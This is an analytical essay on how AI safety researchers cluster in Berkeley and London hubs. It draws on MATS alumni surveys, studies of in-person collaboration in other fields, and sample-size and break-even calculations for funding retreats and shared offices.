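*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 68 active organisations doing technical work on AI safety, a somewhat broader field than alignment. In September 2025 they had the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. Another 45 organisations, with 489 staff, worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The technical organisations' staff had been growing by 21 per cent a year, and at that rate would have reached nearly 800 by December 2026.

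The list gives no cities, but most of the larger organisations have well-known headquarters. Organisations based in the San Francisco Bay Area, such as Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, account for roughly 250 of the 620 people counted, and those based in London, such as the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, account for about 120. Together they make up about three-fifths of the total, though this rough estimate doesn't account for staff who work elsewhere.

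The headcount is also approximate. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. An employee of one Cambridge centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. But an academic commenter thought the total was too low, because many people who work on safety do not belong to a self-described safety organisation.

Conference papers support the academic's view. In 2026 two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 999 papers on AI safety, according to an automated classification of titles and abstracts. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only about 150 had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder. Most of this research seems to come from people outside the organised community, who may never visit its offices or retreats.

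### Offices, venues and events

Berkeley has two shared offices where people from different safety organisations work: Constellation and FAR Labs. FAR Labs belongs to FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also runs workshops in other cities. It scheduled a September 2026 workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for invited researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities. Conferences and retreats often take place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the online forum LessWrong.

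The main shared office in London is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a non-profit that houses organisations, independent researchers and training programmes. According to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), LISA has agreed to rent 82,000 square feet across six floors of a new building and expects to move in during 2027. LISA's chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, said it had already outgrown its current space. If each person needs 150 square feet, the new offices could hold about 550 people, close to the 620 technical staff counted worldwide in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken offices in the area.

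Besides office space, MATS gives fellows a mentor, a research manager, a stipend, money for computing, lunches and dinners, and housing in Berkeley or a housing allowance in London. The programme is expanding to three cohorts a year. The first autumn cohort, advertised in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, ran for about ten weeks instead of the usual twelve. Most fellows who apply to continue afterwards get an extension of at least six months. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, they work mainly from the London or Berkeley office but may also work remotely.

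Other programmes, such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, operate largely online. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects projects from these two and from the MATS and Pivotal fellowships to find out which research themes the field is prioritising. A list of themes doesn't show whether people in the online programmes learn as much or find as many collaborators as people who meet in person.

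### Whom MATS alumni met

In 2024 MATS surveyed all participants in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46 per cent) replied. Of those, 63 per cent had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54 per cent had met a mentor or adviser. Fifteen per cent had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about.

The 63 per cent who had met a collaborator were about 45 people. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of those who didn't answer the survey had met one, to 83 per cent, if all of them had. It is probably below 63 per cent, because alumni who are still in the field and on good terms with MATS are more likely to answer.

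The survey did not report how many of these collaborations produced anything, so even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that the median fellow found five "potential future collaborators" that winter. The median for the previous summer was six. Yet 46 per cent of the alumni surveyed in 2024 said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators. Some potential collaborators evidently never become actual ones, as one would expect from the Harvard poster sessions.

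Among MATS alumni, 82 per cent said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 per cent for mentorship. But participants in the two-day CeMENT workshop rarely went on to write papers together. MATS fellows have more time to start something together because they spend weeks in the same office. The measures also differ, since a peer can be valuable as a friend or a source of information without becoming a co-author.

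### What alumni published

By 2024, 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong. MATS also asked what would have happened to this work without the programme, and 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed. (Fewer than 78 per cent had published anything, so this must be a share of those who had.)

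"Possibly" is easy to agree to. Only 8 per cent said that MATS had made their publication much better, and 10 per cent said that it had brought publication forward by more than six months. Alumni therefore credit MATS mostly with getting the work done at all.

The MATS alumni were not asked what they would have produced otherwise, but a few mentioned it when asked about negative effects. One would probably have spent more time learning to code. Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, and a third had paused a PhD to do unrelated work, which slightly damaged relations with their supervisor. These are small examples of displacement, but they mean that the publications MATS made possible are not all a net gain, though not that the alumni chose badly.

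### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the results, gives no response rate, but the rate must have been at least 19 per cent, since only 631 people had taken part in MATS even by 2026. The survey was voluntary, and according to the analysis, the replies came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni.

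This time the survey asked how MATS had helped. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills came first in the analysis's own table, although the analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered most and that alumni named skills less often. Connections came third, named by about a fifth of the 123 respondents. That is far below the 63 per cent who had met a collaborator in the earlier survey, but the figures are compatible, because someone can meet a collaborator without thinking that this was how the programme helped them.

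The employment figures are hard to believe. In the most recent cohort, 94 per cent of respondents are listed as working for an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent as working for a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI. A few people might belong in both groups, but probably not nearly everyone, so the analysis probably sorted employers incorrectly. The counts in the table above need less processing and are safer to use.

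### Fellows in London, Berkeley and elsewhere

The best opportunity to compare people in a hub with those outside one came in 2024, when 36 fellows continued their research for four months after the main programme. Bartsch, in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, reports that about 16 fellows (45 per cent) worked from LISA in London, 4 (11 per cent) from FAR Labs in Berkeley and 16 (45 per cent) remotely.

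All the fellows had been through the same selection and the same main programme, so they were more alike than hub residents and outsiders usually are. About 75 per cent published their results in some form, but Bartsch does not break this figure down by location, so it can't show whether the remote fellows did worse. The surveys would not help much either, because 16 fellows, most of them based at LISA, answered the one at the end of the extension, and 18 answered a follow-up about five months later.

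A breakdown by location would still have been open to selection bias, because fellows were not assigned to a place. Fellows worked remotely mainly because of visas or personal reasons, and a visa problem can also make it harder to get a job afterwards. Location would also have been an imperfect measure of office attendance, because only 58 per cent of the London fellows came to LISA regularly, and 17 per cent had signed up for it but spent little or no time there.

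Some fellows who worked remotely said they felt more isolated than in the main programme, or that they missed its collaborative energy. Past fellows advised anyone planning to work remotely to at least visit London or Berkeley, and to look for collaborators early.

Fellows described the main programme as a "melting pot of ideas" and the extension as the time when they finished experiments and wrote papers. One fellow, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part because it was less structured and left more time to explore and collaborate. MATS already follows the pattern suggested by the studies of video meetings, in which people meet in person while choosing a project and can then carry it out from elsewhere. Nearly half the fellows worked remotely during the extension, so this is feasible, though they may still have lost something by being apart.

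Being in the same programme did not guarantee that the right people met. In one case, new fellows set out to extend a former fellow's work without knowing of that person. Bartsch estimates that an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. The problem was finding the right person, and the remedy was an email from someone who knew both projects. MATS's research managers can make such introductions for the projects they supervise, but Bartsch thinks this would be difficult across whole cohorts.

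### Selective admission and benefits that arrive together

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort and about 120 received offers. For the next cohort, which starts in January 2027, MATS gave applicants a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in its largest research area, experiments on machine-learning models, took standardised assessments that included 3 to 5 hours of coding. Mentors then ranked the remaining candidates, often after interviews.

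People selected for MATS would often have done well without it. If 60 per cent of them would have found work in alignment anyway, MATS raised the share by 15 percentage points, to its reported 75 per cent. If 75 per cent would have done so anyway, MATS made no difference to how many entered the field. The published figure fits both cases, and only a comparison with similar applicants who didn't get in could distinguish them. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that many were already strongly committed.

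The second problem is that fellows receive several kinds of support at once. Someone who moves to Berkeley for MATS gains colleagues, but also a mentor, a stipend, computing power and twelve weeks free of other duties. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 reported getting 10 per cent more done because of research management alone, and a manager could provide much of that help by video. Alumni can say which parts of the programme they valued, but they have never experienced those parts without the rest.

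None of these MATS surveys and retrospectives is a randomised trial or a natural experiment on meeting in person. MATS could run a lottery among applicants near the cut-off, as the organisers of CeMENT did, but this would test the whole programme. To test in-person contact alone, MATS would have to give some admitted fellows the same mentors, money and management remotely.

Visa decisions come closest to a natural experiment, because they move some fellows from one hub to another. Most MATS fellows in summer 2026 were due to work in Berkeley, but *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a notice for applicants, offers London to those who could not get an American visa. Comparing the two groups might show whether Berkeley is better than London for a new researcher, but not whether either is better than working from home.

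### The case for concentrating in a few places

Supporters of hubs argue that people learn faster and come to trust each other when they work side by side. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Founders have to know and trust one another, and MATS let them get acquainted and see each other's work before committing to anything. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research organisation Timaeus, calls the in-person programme the most impactful two months he has been part of.

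A new organisation is a much larger outcome than a joint paper, but most studies of contact count publications and would miss it. Apollo had about 19 staff in the 2025 headcount. Many of them would presumably have worked on safety elsewhere, so Apollo's benefit to the field is smaller than their total work. Still, a few cases like this could outweigh many ordinary collaborations. They are too rare for a survey of 72 people to measure their frequency reliably.

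Johannes Treutlein, now at Anthropic, calls MATS a "matchmaker" that led to work with the researcher Evan Hubinger. Jay Bailey went home to Australia after the programme and later got funding for a project with a collaborator met at MATS. Both cases fit the search-cost account. Bailey's also suggests that some of the benefit of a hub can outlast a stay of a few months, which supports visits more than permanent moves.

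All of these statements come from the page where MATS recruits new applicants. They are good evidence that such things happen but poor evidence of how often, because people who went home without a collaborator or left the field are unlikely to appear on that page. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that MATS had made them feel they had no place in the community and had slowed their involvement.

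### The case against

The most serious objection is that people who work together may come to think alike. One alumnus said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". This saves a newcomer a great deal of time, but if most newcomers learn from the same group of mentors, they may also adopt the same mistakes. Researchers don't yet know which approach will work, so they have reason to try several. The laboratories at Jussieu also cited more similar work after they became neighbours.

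Thomas Larsen, a former MATS fellow, now works at the AI Futures Project. Before MATS he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical approach to reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked maths and had no view of his own about what mattered. Afterwards he felt able to concentrate on the most important parts of the problem. The field gained from this change if he judged those parts correctly, but if he was wrong and others in Berkeley shared his judgement, it lost someone who might have found a different route. The published alumni survey results cover jobs, papers, funding and contacts, so they can't show whether fellows' opinions converge.

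Visas are a more concrete barrier. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the fellows who answered the survey at the end of the 2024 extension raised concerns about visas or location. Some mentioned the few opportunities outside the Bay Area, or the lack of a local research community in countries such as India. Non-citizens could typically visit the United States for up to three months, while Britain allowed them to do independent research for up to six. MATS now pays for a J-1 visa, an American visa for exchange visitors, but this helps only for the length of the programme. If many talented people cannot legally stay at a hub for long, its membership will depend partly on nationality.

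High living costs have a similar effect. MATS's donors pay for housing during the fellowship, and researchers pay for it afterward. In the follow-up to the 2024 extension, a third of respondents were doing independent research, and some fellows had worried about depending on grants. Independent researchers who settle in Berkeley or London need larger grants to do the same amount of work.

Some people also don't want to live in Berkeley. Several fellows already based in the United States chose to work remotely during the 2024 extension instead of going there, and gave no reason beyond personal preference. Only about four of the 36 fellows worked at FAR Labs. London was the traditional base for the extension, so this doesn't prove that Berkeley has little to offer, but the fellows had just spent ten weeks in the main programme and knew what they were giving up.

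Concentration also makes the field dependent on a few hosts and the people who run them. According to MATS, its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, and its chief operating officer co-founded LISA. Kidd also sits on LISA's board and advises several other programmes. This overlap probably makes it easier to find desks for fellows and to learn who is looking for collaborators. It also means a poor decision or a funder's withdrawal could affect the training programme and the office at once. Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so organisations in different cities may be less independent of each other than they look.

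LISA's expansion reduces the field's dependence on Berkeley and gives people who cannot get an American visa somewhere else to go. Bar says the new building will have room for organisations "that do not exist yet". If they move in, a larger share of London's researchers will have the same landlord.

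## Whether the findings apply to a small field, and whether an effect could be detected there

None of the natural experiments or trials took place in AI alignment, so a causal estimate for the field has to come from studies of chemists, political scientists or medical researchers, or from a new study. An estimate from those other disciplines could be too high or too low for alignment, because meeting may affect a field of several hundred people differently than it affects a large discipline.

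### Why a small field might gain less

Finding collaborators should be easy where people already know one another, and alignment researchers look like an extreme case. They post on the same forum, often long before a journal would have published the work, and many have passed through the same few programmes and offices. A retreat would introduce few of them to strangers, so most of its benefit would have to come from making joint work easier, which it would do only while they were together.

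### Why it might gain more

The field is growing too fast for everyone to know everyone. If technical staff increase by 21 per cent a year, about 32 per cent of them joined within the past two years, even if nobody left. Of all possible pairs, 53 per cent then include at least one of these newcomers. Introductions can fail even within one programme, as they did for the MATS fellows who set out to extend a former fellow's project without knowing of that person.

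Papers also leave a lot out, even when they are published quickly. People rarely write up experiments they gave up on, their doubts about a popular method, or what they plan to do next. Some of the largest employers are companies that keep part of their work confidential.

A good match may also be harder to replace in a small field. Suppose each possible partner's suitability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. With 99 candidates, the best scores 99 on average and the second-best 98, so settling for the second-best loses only one point. With four candidates, the averages are 80 and 60, a loss of 20 points.

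But a researcher with only four candidates could email all of them in an afternoon. Finding the right person is more valuable in a small field but also easier, so a retreat adds most for people who don't yet know who their candidates are.

### Similar and dissimilar partners

If familiarity limits the gains from meeting, people who work on similar topics should benefit least. The evidence on this conflicts. At Jussieu the gain seemed larger for laboratories with different topics, while at Harvard it came entirely from people interested in the same clinical area. The Jussieu result suggests that a gathering of only alignment researchers would achieve little, while the Harvard result suggests that it could achieve a lot.

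The two results would fit together if similarity matters less than whether people have already met. Harvard's specialists were spread across 17 institutions, so two neurologists could easily be strangers, while researchers in similar laboratories on a single Paris campus had probably already met. This is a guess, since both results rest on small numbers, but it would mean that in Berkeley newcomers gain most from another meeting and established researchers least.

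People outside the organised community might gain too. Catalini found that collaborations were more likely to have a high impact when the laboratories would have had difficulty finding each other, and suggests bringing together groups that do not share conferences or journals. In political science, Campos and colleagues found that the link between conferences and successful joint publications was strongest for new teams and for teams whose members worked in different places. The obvious candidates in alignment are academics who write safety papers for machine-learning conferences but have no visible tie to a safety organisation.

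### Distance and personal ties among mathematicians

Mathematics is a useful comparison because its researchers need little equipment and have shared preprints online since 1992. If online publication removed the difficulty of finding papers, mathematicians should find relevant ones regardless of whom they know or where the authors live. Head, Li and Minondo (2019) tested this in *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* with 29,404 citations between mathematics papers.

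They assume that a paper gets cited only if it is relevant and the citing author knows of it. To hold relevance roughly constant, they compared each citing paper with others from the same year and the same narrow subject that could have cited the same work but didn't. They then added 14 kinds of personal tie, such as having written together, worked at the same institution, or had the same doctoral adviser. The table gives their coefficients as changes in the odds of citation.

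| Difference between citing and cited authors | Ignoring ties | Counting ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km apart instead of at the same institution | −82% | −56% |
| Twice as far apart | −5% | −3% |
| In different countries | −21% | −9% |
| In countries with different languages | −8% | −2% (not significant) |

About half of the effect of distance remains after accounting for ties between mathematicians. The other half arises because they tend to live near people they know. For example, thirty per cent work at the university where they took their doctorate.

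The remaining effect shrank over time. For citations made from 2005 to 2009, doubling the distance between two institutions lowered the odds of a citation by about 1 per cent, which Head and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. That figure excludes the advantage of being at the same institution, which is by far the largest effect in the table.

The effect of ties did not fade in the same way. An additional tie raised the odds of citation by 72 per cent around 1990 and by 94 per cent around 2007, although preprints and search engines had spread in the meantime. This is fairly strong evidence that finding relevant work still takes effort in a field that publishes everything online.

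Ties also mattered most for papers that people were least likely to know about. One tie raised the odds of citation by 105 per cent for papers up to nine years old and by 72 per cent for older ones. A tie raised the odds by 121 per cent for papers in a different branch of mathematics, compared with 77 per cent in the same branch. Nearly all alignment research is less than nine years old, so alignment researchers should depend heavily on whom they know.

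Two people with a tie, such as a shared adviser, may cite each other because they care about the same problems rather than because of the tie. With the strictest controls for subject, the average effect of a tie fell from 80 to 46 per cent, and shared interests may still explain some of the remainder.

The ties in the study are also much stronger than an introduction at a retreat. The study found 46 per cent higher odds of citing each other among people who had once worked at the same institution and had since moved apart. Head and colleagues studied briefer contact at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, an annual American conference with about 1,460 participants. Being at the same conference made almost no difference to citations. Being there when the other person presented the paper in question multiplied the odds of citing it by 8.3, but much of that may be selection, because mathematicians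 probably go in the years when the programme includes papers on their own subject.

The closest evidence from computer science is the study of clashing conference talks, which did not measure distance or personal ties. Head and colleagues call their broader lessons tentative until studies of other fields confirm them. A similar study of alignment would be awkward to run, because much of the field's work appears in forum posts that citation databases do not cover.

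### How many people a study would need

Alignment could run its own trial, but the field may be too small to give a clear answer. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual formula is:

number in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the meeting and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power).

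With the rates from the cancelled political science meeting, 13.2 and 15.6 per cent, the sum in brackets is 0.246 and the squared difference is 0.000576, so each group needs about 3,350 people. The total of 6,700 is nearly 11 times the 620 technical staff counted in 2025.

Detecting a difference between the Harvard rates of joint grant applications, 0.16 and 0.28 per cent, would take about 24,000 pairs in each group. There are 191,890 possible pairs among 620 people, but a retreat for 80 has only 3,160. The study would therefore need eight retreats and eight similar groups that did not meet, or 1,280 people if no one belonged to more than one group.

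The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs that share a member are not, since one keen researcher who applies for grants with five people adds five successes. At an 80-person retreat, each pair shares a member with 156 others. If the outcomes of overlapping pairs have a correlation of only 0.01, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of 1 + 156 × 0.01 = 2.56, to about 61,000 per group, which would take about 19 retreats and 19 comparison groups.

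Suppose all 620 people agreed to take part and a lottery sent half of them (310) to a meeting. The trial would have 80 per cent power only if the meeting raised the rate from 13.2 to about 21.7 per cent. That effect is three and a half times as large as the one in political science. For a single retreat with 80 people in each group, the rate would have to reach about 31 per cent for the same power.

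### What a failure to find an effect would mean

If the true effect were the same as in political science, the trial with 310 people per group would detect it only about 14 per cent of the time. The trial would give a statistically null result about 86 per cent of the time if the meeting worked and 95 per cent of the time if it had no effect. A funder who initially put the probability that the meeting works at 50 per cent should lower it to about 48 per cent after a null result.

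A positive result from such a trial would also overstate the effect, because the measured difference would be significant only if it were at least 5.5 percentage points, more than twice the true difference.

Effects on other outcomes can be detected with fewer people. The CeMENT trial detected an effect with 365 applicants because it counted all of each woman's papers before tenure and the gain was large. An alignment trial of that size could probably detect a similar benefit from mentoring. Adjusting for each person's earlier output would also help, though newcomers have little of it.

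Organisers could also pool data from several years of retreats, but that works only if a paper represents about as much research in the last year as in the first. AI has made this assumption hard to defend.

### More papers per researcher

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives a figure of about 800 for the 2025 and 2026 conferences. This almost certainly means 800 each, because the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027 after submissions to two similar conferences rose by 50 and 66 per cent. Submissions to STOC therefore roughly doubled in a year, even though it had limited each author to five papers and asked for a 20- to 30-minute video explaining each one. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference where many safety papers appear, rose from 12,000 for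 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

Some of the additional papers are important, but a count of papers doesn't distinguish them from mediocre ones. STOC's organisers write that AI makes it much easier to solve major open problems without understanding them, and they also expect many more mediocre papers.

A study could adjust for growth that affected everyone equally, but AI use varies between people. Suppose researchers at a retreat learn about a better coding agent and publish twice as much afterwards. The retreat caused the increase, but a short online tutorial might have done the same. If uneven AI use widens the differences in how much people publish, any given effect would also be harder to detect.

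AI may also reduce the care that goes into each paper. *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* (李, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a model co-written by the biologist Carl Bergstrom that draws on the theory of how animals forage. An animal leaves a patch of food sooner when the next patch is easy to reach. Similarly, a scientist who can start and write up a new project quickly has less reason to spend another month improving the current one. The model predicts more papers without an improvement in quality, even when the AI works perfectly. Bergstrom would judge scientists by their five best papers. That would also be a better outcome measure for a trial of retreats than the number of papers, provided the assessors didn't know who had attended.

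### Whether AI replaces collaborators

The causal studies of meetings and hubs come from a time when researchers who needed help with code or statistics usually had to ask a person. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) examines what has happened since, using records of more than 300 million works. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, the trend shifted upwards in 23 of 26 fields, and in 11 the share began to rise. The shift was about 1.7 percentage points a year in mathematics and computer science, but close to zero in chemistry and physics, where AI cannot run the equipment.

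The shift also appeared among people who had never published alone. Researchers who published alone stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint work but covered a range 23 per cent narrower than those who published with co-authors. Matsui takes this as a sign that AI now does tasks that co-authors used to do. The timing is only suggestive, since journal papers from early 2023 were mostly written before ChatGPT existed. But the contrast between computational and laboratory fields supports the explanation. Alignment research consists largely of code, mathematics and writing, so it should resemble computer science more than chemistry.

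Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated the share of text that AI had modified in 144,930 articles, and found that heavier use went with smaller and less experienced teams. The link with team size was weaker in the Nature journals. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) also found that after 2022, authors who were not native English speakers had smaller teams and fewer native speakers among their co-authors. AI may have replaced colleagues who polished the English, but political tension between the United States and China also reduced collaboration. Neither study can establish the cause.

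Less co-authorship doesn't necessarily mean less contact. *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks* (Rizzo, 2026) followed more than 12,000 office workers while their employer introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant in stages. The assistant increased the time they spent collaborating and the number of colleagues they dealt with, though they also focused more on people they already knew well. The staged introduction makes this the best causal evidence of the four, but the workers were not scientists, and an office assistant does far less than a system that can carry out a research project.

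In science, AI use seems to go with less exchange between researchers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, according to a *Nature* study reported in Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). As AI spread, the range of topics shrank by 4.63 per cent and interaction between scientists fell by 22 per cent, according to *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. If researchers are drifting towards the same topics and talking to one another less, meetings that mix people from different areas could become more valuable.

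AI also does some of what colleagues do at the start of a project. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Those exploring a new direction often asked it what to investigate. Researchers who can get ideas this way at any hour may need fewer dinner conversations with colleagues, though the AI's answers may leave out that another group abandoned the same idea last month.

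As AI speeds up some parts of research, the other parts limit progress more. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of over 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a large demand for checking AI output. Suppose a project done at a distance takes eight weeks of coding and two weeks of discussion, and sharing an office would cut the discussion to one week. Sharing an office then saves a tenth of the total time. If AI cuts the coding to one week, sharing an office saves a third. But if one of the two partners mainly wrote the code, the other may now do the project alone.

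## What retreats, workshops and hubs cost for each collaboration they add

A funder who can't run a large enough trial still has to decide whether to pay for the next retreat. Prices for alignment venues and programmes are fairly easy to find, but estimates of their effects are not. Every effect estimate used here therefore comes from another field, on the assumption that alignment researchers would respond as medical scientists, chemists or laboratories in Paris did.

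### Renting a venue

When Lighthaven opened for bookings in 2023, it charged roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences. In April 2026, its listing on PartySlate, a website for event venues, gave a price of $50 to $125 per person, without catering. The listing also covers weddings and other events that may last only an evening, so its prices aren't directly comparable with the 2023 rates. Some groups get large discounts or pay nothing.

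Renovating the Lighthaven campus cost $7 million to $8 million, by an estimate from about the end of 2024. Visitors pay most of its annual expenses, and donors cover the rest. Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, puts the year's expenses at about $3.6 million, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and revenue at about $3.2 million. It gives the donors' share as around $500,000 and counts more than 35 programmes and large events, so the subsidy was at most about $14,000 for each.

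Much of the cost of running a campus is the same whether or not anyone visits. Around 2024, Lightcone applied for funding on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. It budgeted $1.1 million a year for interest and property tax, $1.1 million for maintenance and supplies, and $0.3 million for core staff. Its campus was then about 45 per cent full, so another retreat in an empty week would have added little to the total.

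In 2024 Lightcone charged many organisers at its Lighthaven venue a price halfway between what their event cost it to host and the most they would pay before choosing another venue. On average, organisers put that maximum at about twice the hosting cost. At that ratio, a retreat priced at $48,000 would cost Lightcone about $32,000 to host, and its organiser would pay at most about $64,000. That maximum measures how much better Lighthaven is than the next-best venue, not whether the retreat is worth holding. Organisers also had a reason to understate it, because a higher figure raised their price.

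Some events need no subsidy. LessOnline, a conference for bloggers that Lightcone runs at Lighthaven, drew more than 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. When attendees pay for an event themselves, a funder has less need to estimate what it is worth, although people also pay for events because they enjoy them.

### Fellowships, shared offices and small workshops

In late 2025 MATS's chief executive, Ryan Kidd, said that each additional fellow costs $40,800. Much of this would be needed even if the fellows never met. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a page from mid-2026, lists a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week of computing for each fellow, or $39,000 over 12 weeks. The remaining $1,800 could hardly cover housing, meals and staff, so fellows probably use less computing than they are allowed, or the $40,800 leaves something out. Even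 if fellows used no computing, running the programme remotely would save at most $25,800 per fellow, because the stipend would still be paid. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists similar terms, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month of computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks.

Grants are a rough guide to the cost of shared offices, though they may not cover the whole budget and often don't specify a period. *Constellation — Coworking Space*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), records $3 million in June 2023 for an office used by people from roughly 20 organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* records another $3.2 million in April 2024. Constellation received a further $16.75 million in June 2024, but Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists research, workshops, residencies and fellowships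 among the grant's purposes, so that sum is not the cost of the office alone.

LISA, London's shared office, has received much less. It got £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, after earlier grants of £563,600 and £640,000, the second for two years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space* lists an undated grant of $280,000 for FAR Labs in Berkeley.

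A specialist workshop at a university can cost less than a week at a venue. In October 2023 the University of California, Berkeley, received $26,000 for a small workshop on AI alignment and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The money also paid for a co-organiser to attend three machine-learning conferences, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of California, Berkeley — AI Alignment Workshop*.

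### The break-even rule

A meeting is worth paying for, as far as new collaborations go, if this is positive:

net benefit = N × p × s × V − M − T

- N is the number of pairs who meet.
- p is the added chance that a pair collaborates, above the baseline rate.
- s is the share not displaced. If a joint paper worth $100,000 takes the place of other work worth $75,000, s is 0.25.
- V is the value of a collaboration, before subtracting whatever it displaced.
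- M is the money spent on the venue, travel, food and staff.
- T is the value of what participants would have done with their time.

The meeting breaks even when a collaboration is worth (M + T) ÷ (N × p × s).

The term s is the hardest to estimate without bias, and it is close to zero if the new projects are about as good as the ones they replace.

### A four-day retreat for 60 people

A retreat for 60 people brings together 1,770 possible pairs. If it raises each pair's chance of collaborating by 0.12 percentage points, the estimate from the poster sessions at Harvard, it adds about 2.1 collaborating pairs. At $200 per person per day, the venue costs $48,000 for four days, or about $23,000 per extra pair.

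Participants' time costs more than the venue. A four-day retreat for 60 people takes 240 working days. If a researcher's day is worth $600 ($150,000 over a year of 250 working days), that time is worth $144,000. With the venue and $500 per person for travel and food, the total is $222,000, or about $105,000 per extra pair. Even if Lighthaven charged nothing, each extra pair would still cost about $82,000. An organiser who wants to save money could start by asking whether the retreat could be a day shorter, or whether everyone on the list needs to be there.

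The $144,000 estimate is too high if participants do useful work on their existing projects during the retreat. If half their time is as productive as it would have been at home, the cost per extra pair falls to about $71,000.

Using the 0.12 points from Harvard is a large assumption, since that figure measures joint grant applications, not papers. But four days together could well have a larger effect than one evening.

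### Which assumption decides the answer

The table shows how much each collaboration would have to be worth for the $222,000 retreat to break even. Each row is based on a different estimate of the effect. The first uses the number of pairs lost per person when the storm cancelled the political science meeting. The last assumes that every pair at the retreat would respond as strongly as the Harvard pairs who shared a clinical area.

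| Assumed effect | Extra pairs | Nothing displaced | Half displaced | Three-quarters displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science meeting | 1.1 | $205,000 | $409,000 | $818,000 |
| Harvard, all pairs | 2.1 | $105,000 | $209,000 | $418,000 |
| Harvard, same clinical area | 16.6 | $13,000 | $27,000 | $53,000 |

Three-quarters is roughly the share of lost joint papers that the political scientists seem to have replaced, though that estimate was very imprecise.

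One way to value an ordinary collaboration is by what a funder pays for the work in it. If two people each spend four months on a paper, their time costs $100,000 at the same salary. A funder who pays for such papers presumably thinks each is worth at least that much.

At $100,000, the retreat breaks even in every case in the third row and in none in the first two. Whether it breaks even for ordinary papers therefore depends on the size of the effect, and displacement doesn't change any of the nine results. With three-quarters displaced, the retreat would need to raise the chance of collaborating by 0.5 percentage points to break even, which is about four times the Harvard average and half the Harvard figure for people in the same clinical area. The evidence doesn't rule out an increase that large from a well-planned retreat, but it doesn't show that a typical one achieves it.

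The conclusion changes if a few collaborations are worth much more than the rest. Timaeus, the research organisation led by the MATS alumnus Jesse Hoogland, started with $143,000 from four grantmakers in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution and won a $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calculates that if the first $143,000 had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million.

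Suppose some new collaborations are worth $7.6 million each and the rest are worth $100,000 each. If we use the Harvard average and assume three-quarters are displaced, the retreat breaks even when about 1 in 24 new collaborations is worth the higher amount, and loses money when only 1 in 100 is. No survey or study shows which fraction is closer to the truth, and a funder could defend either.

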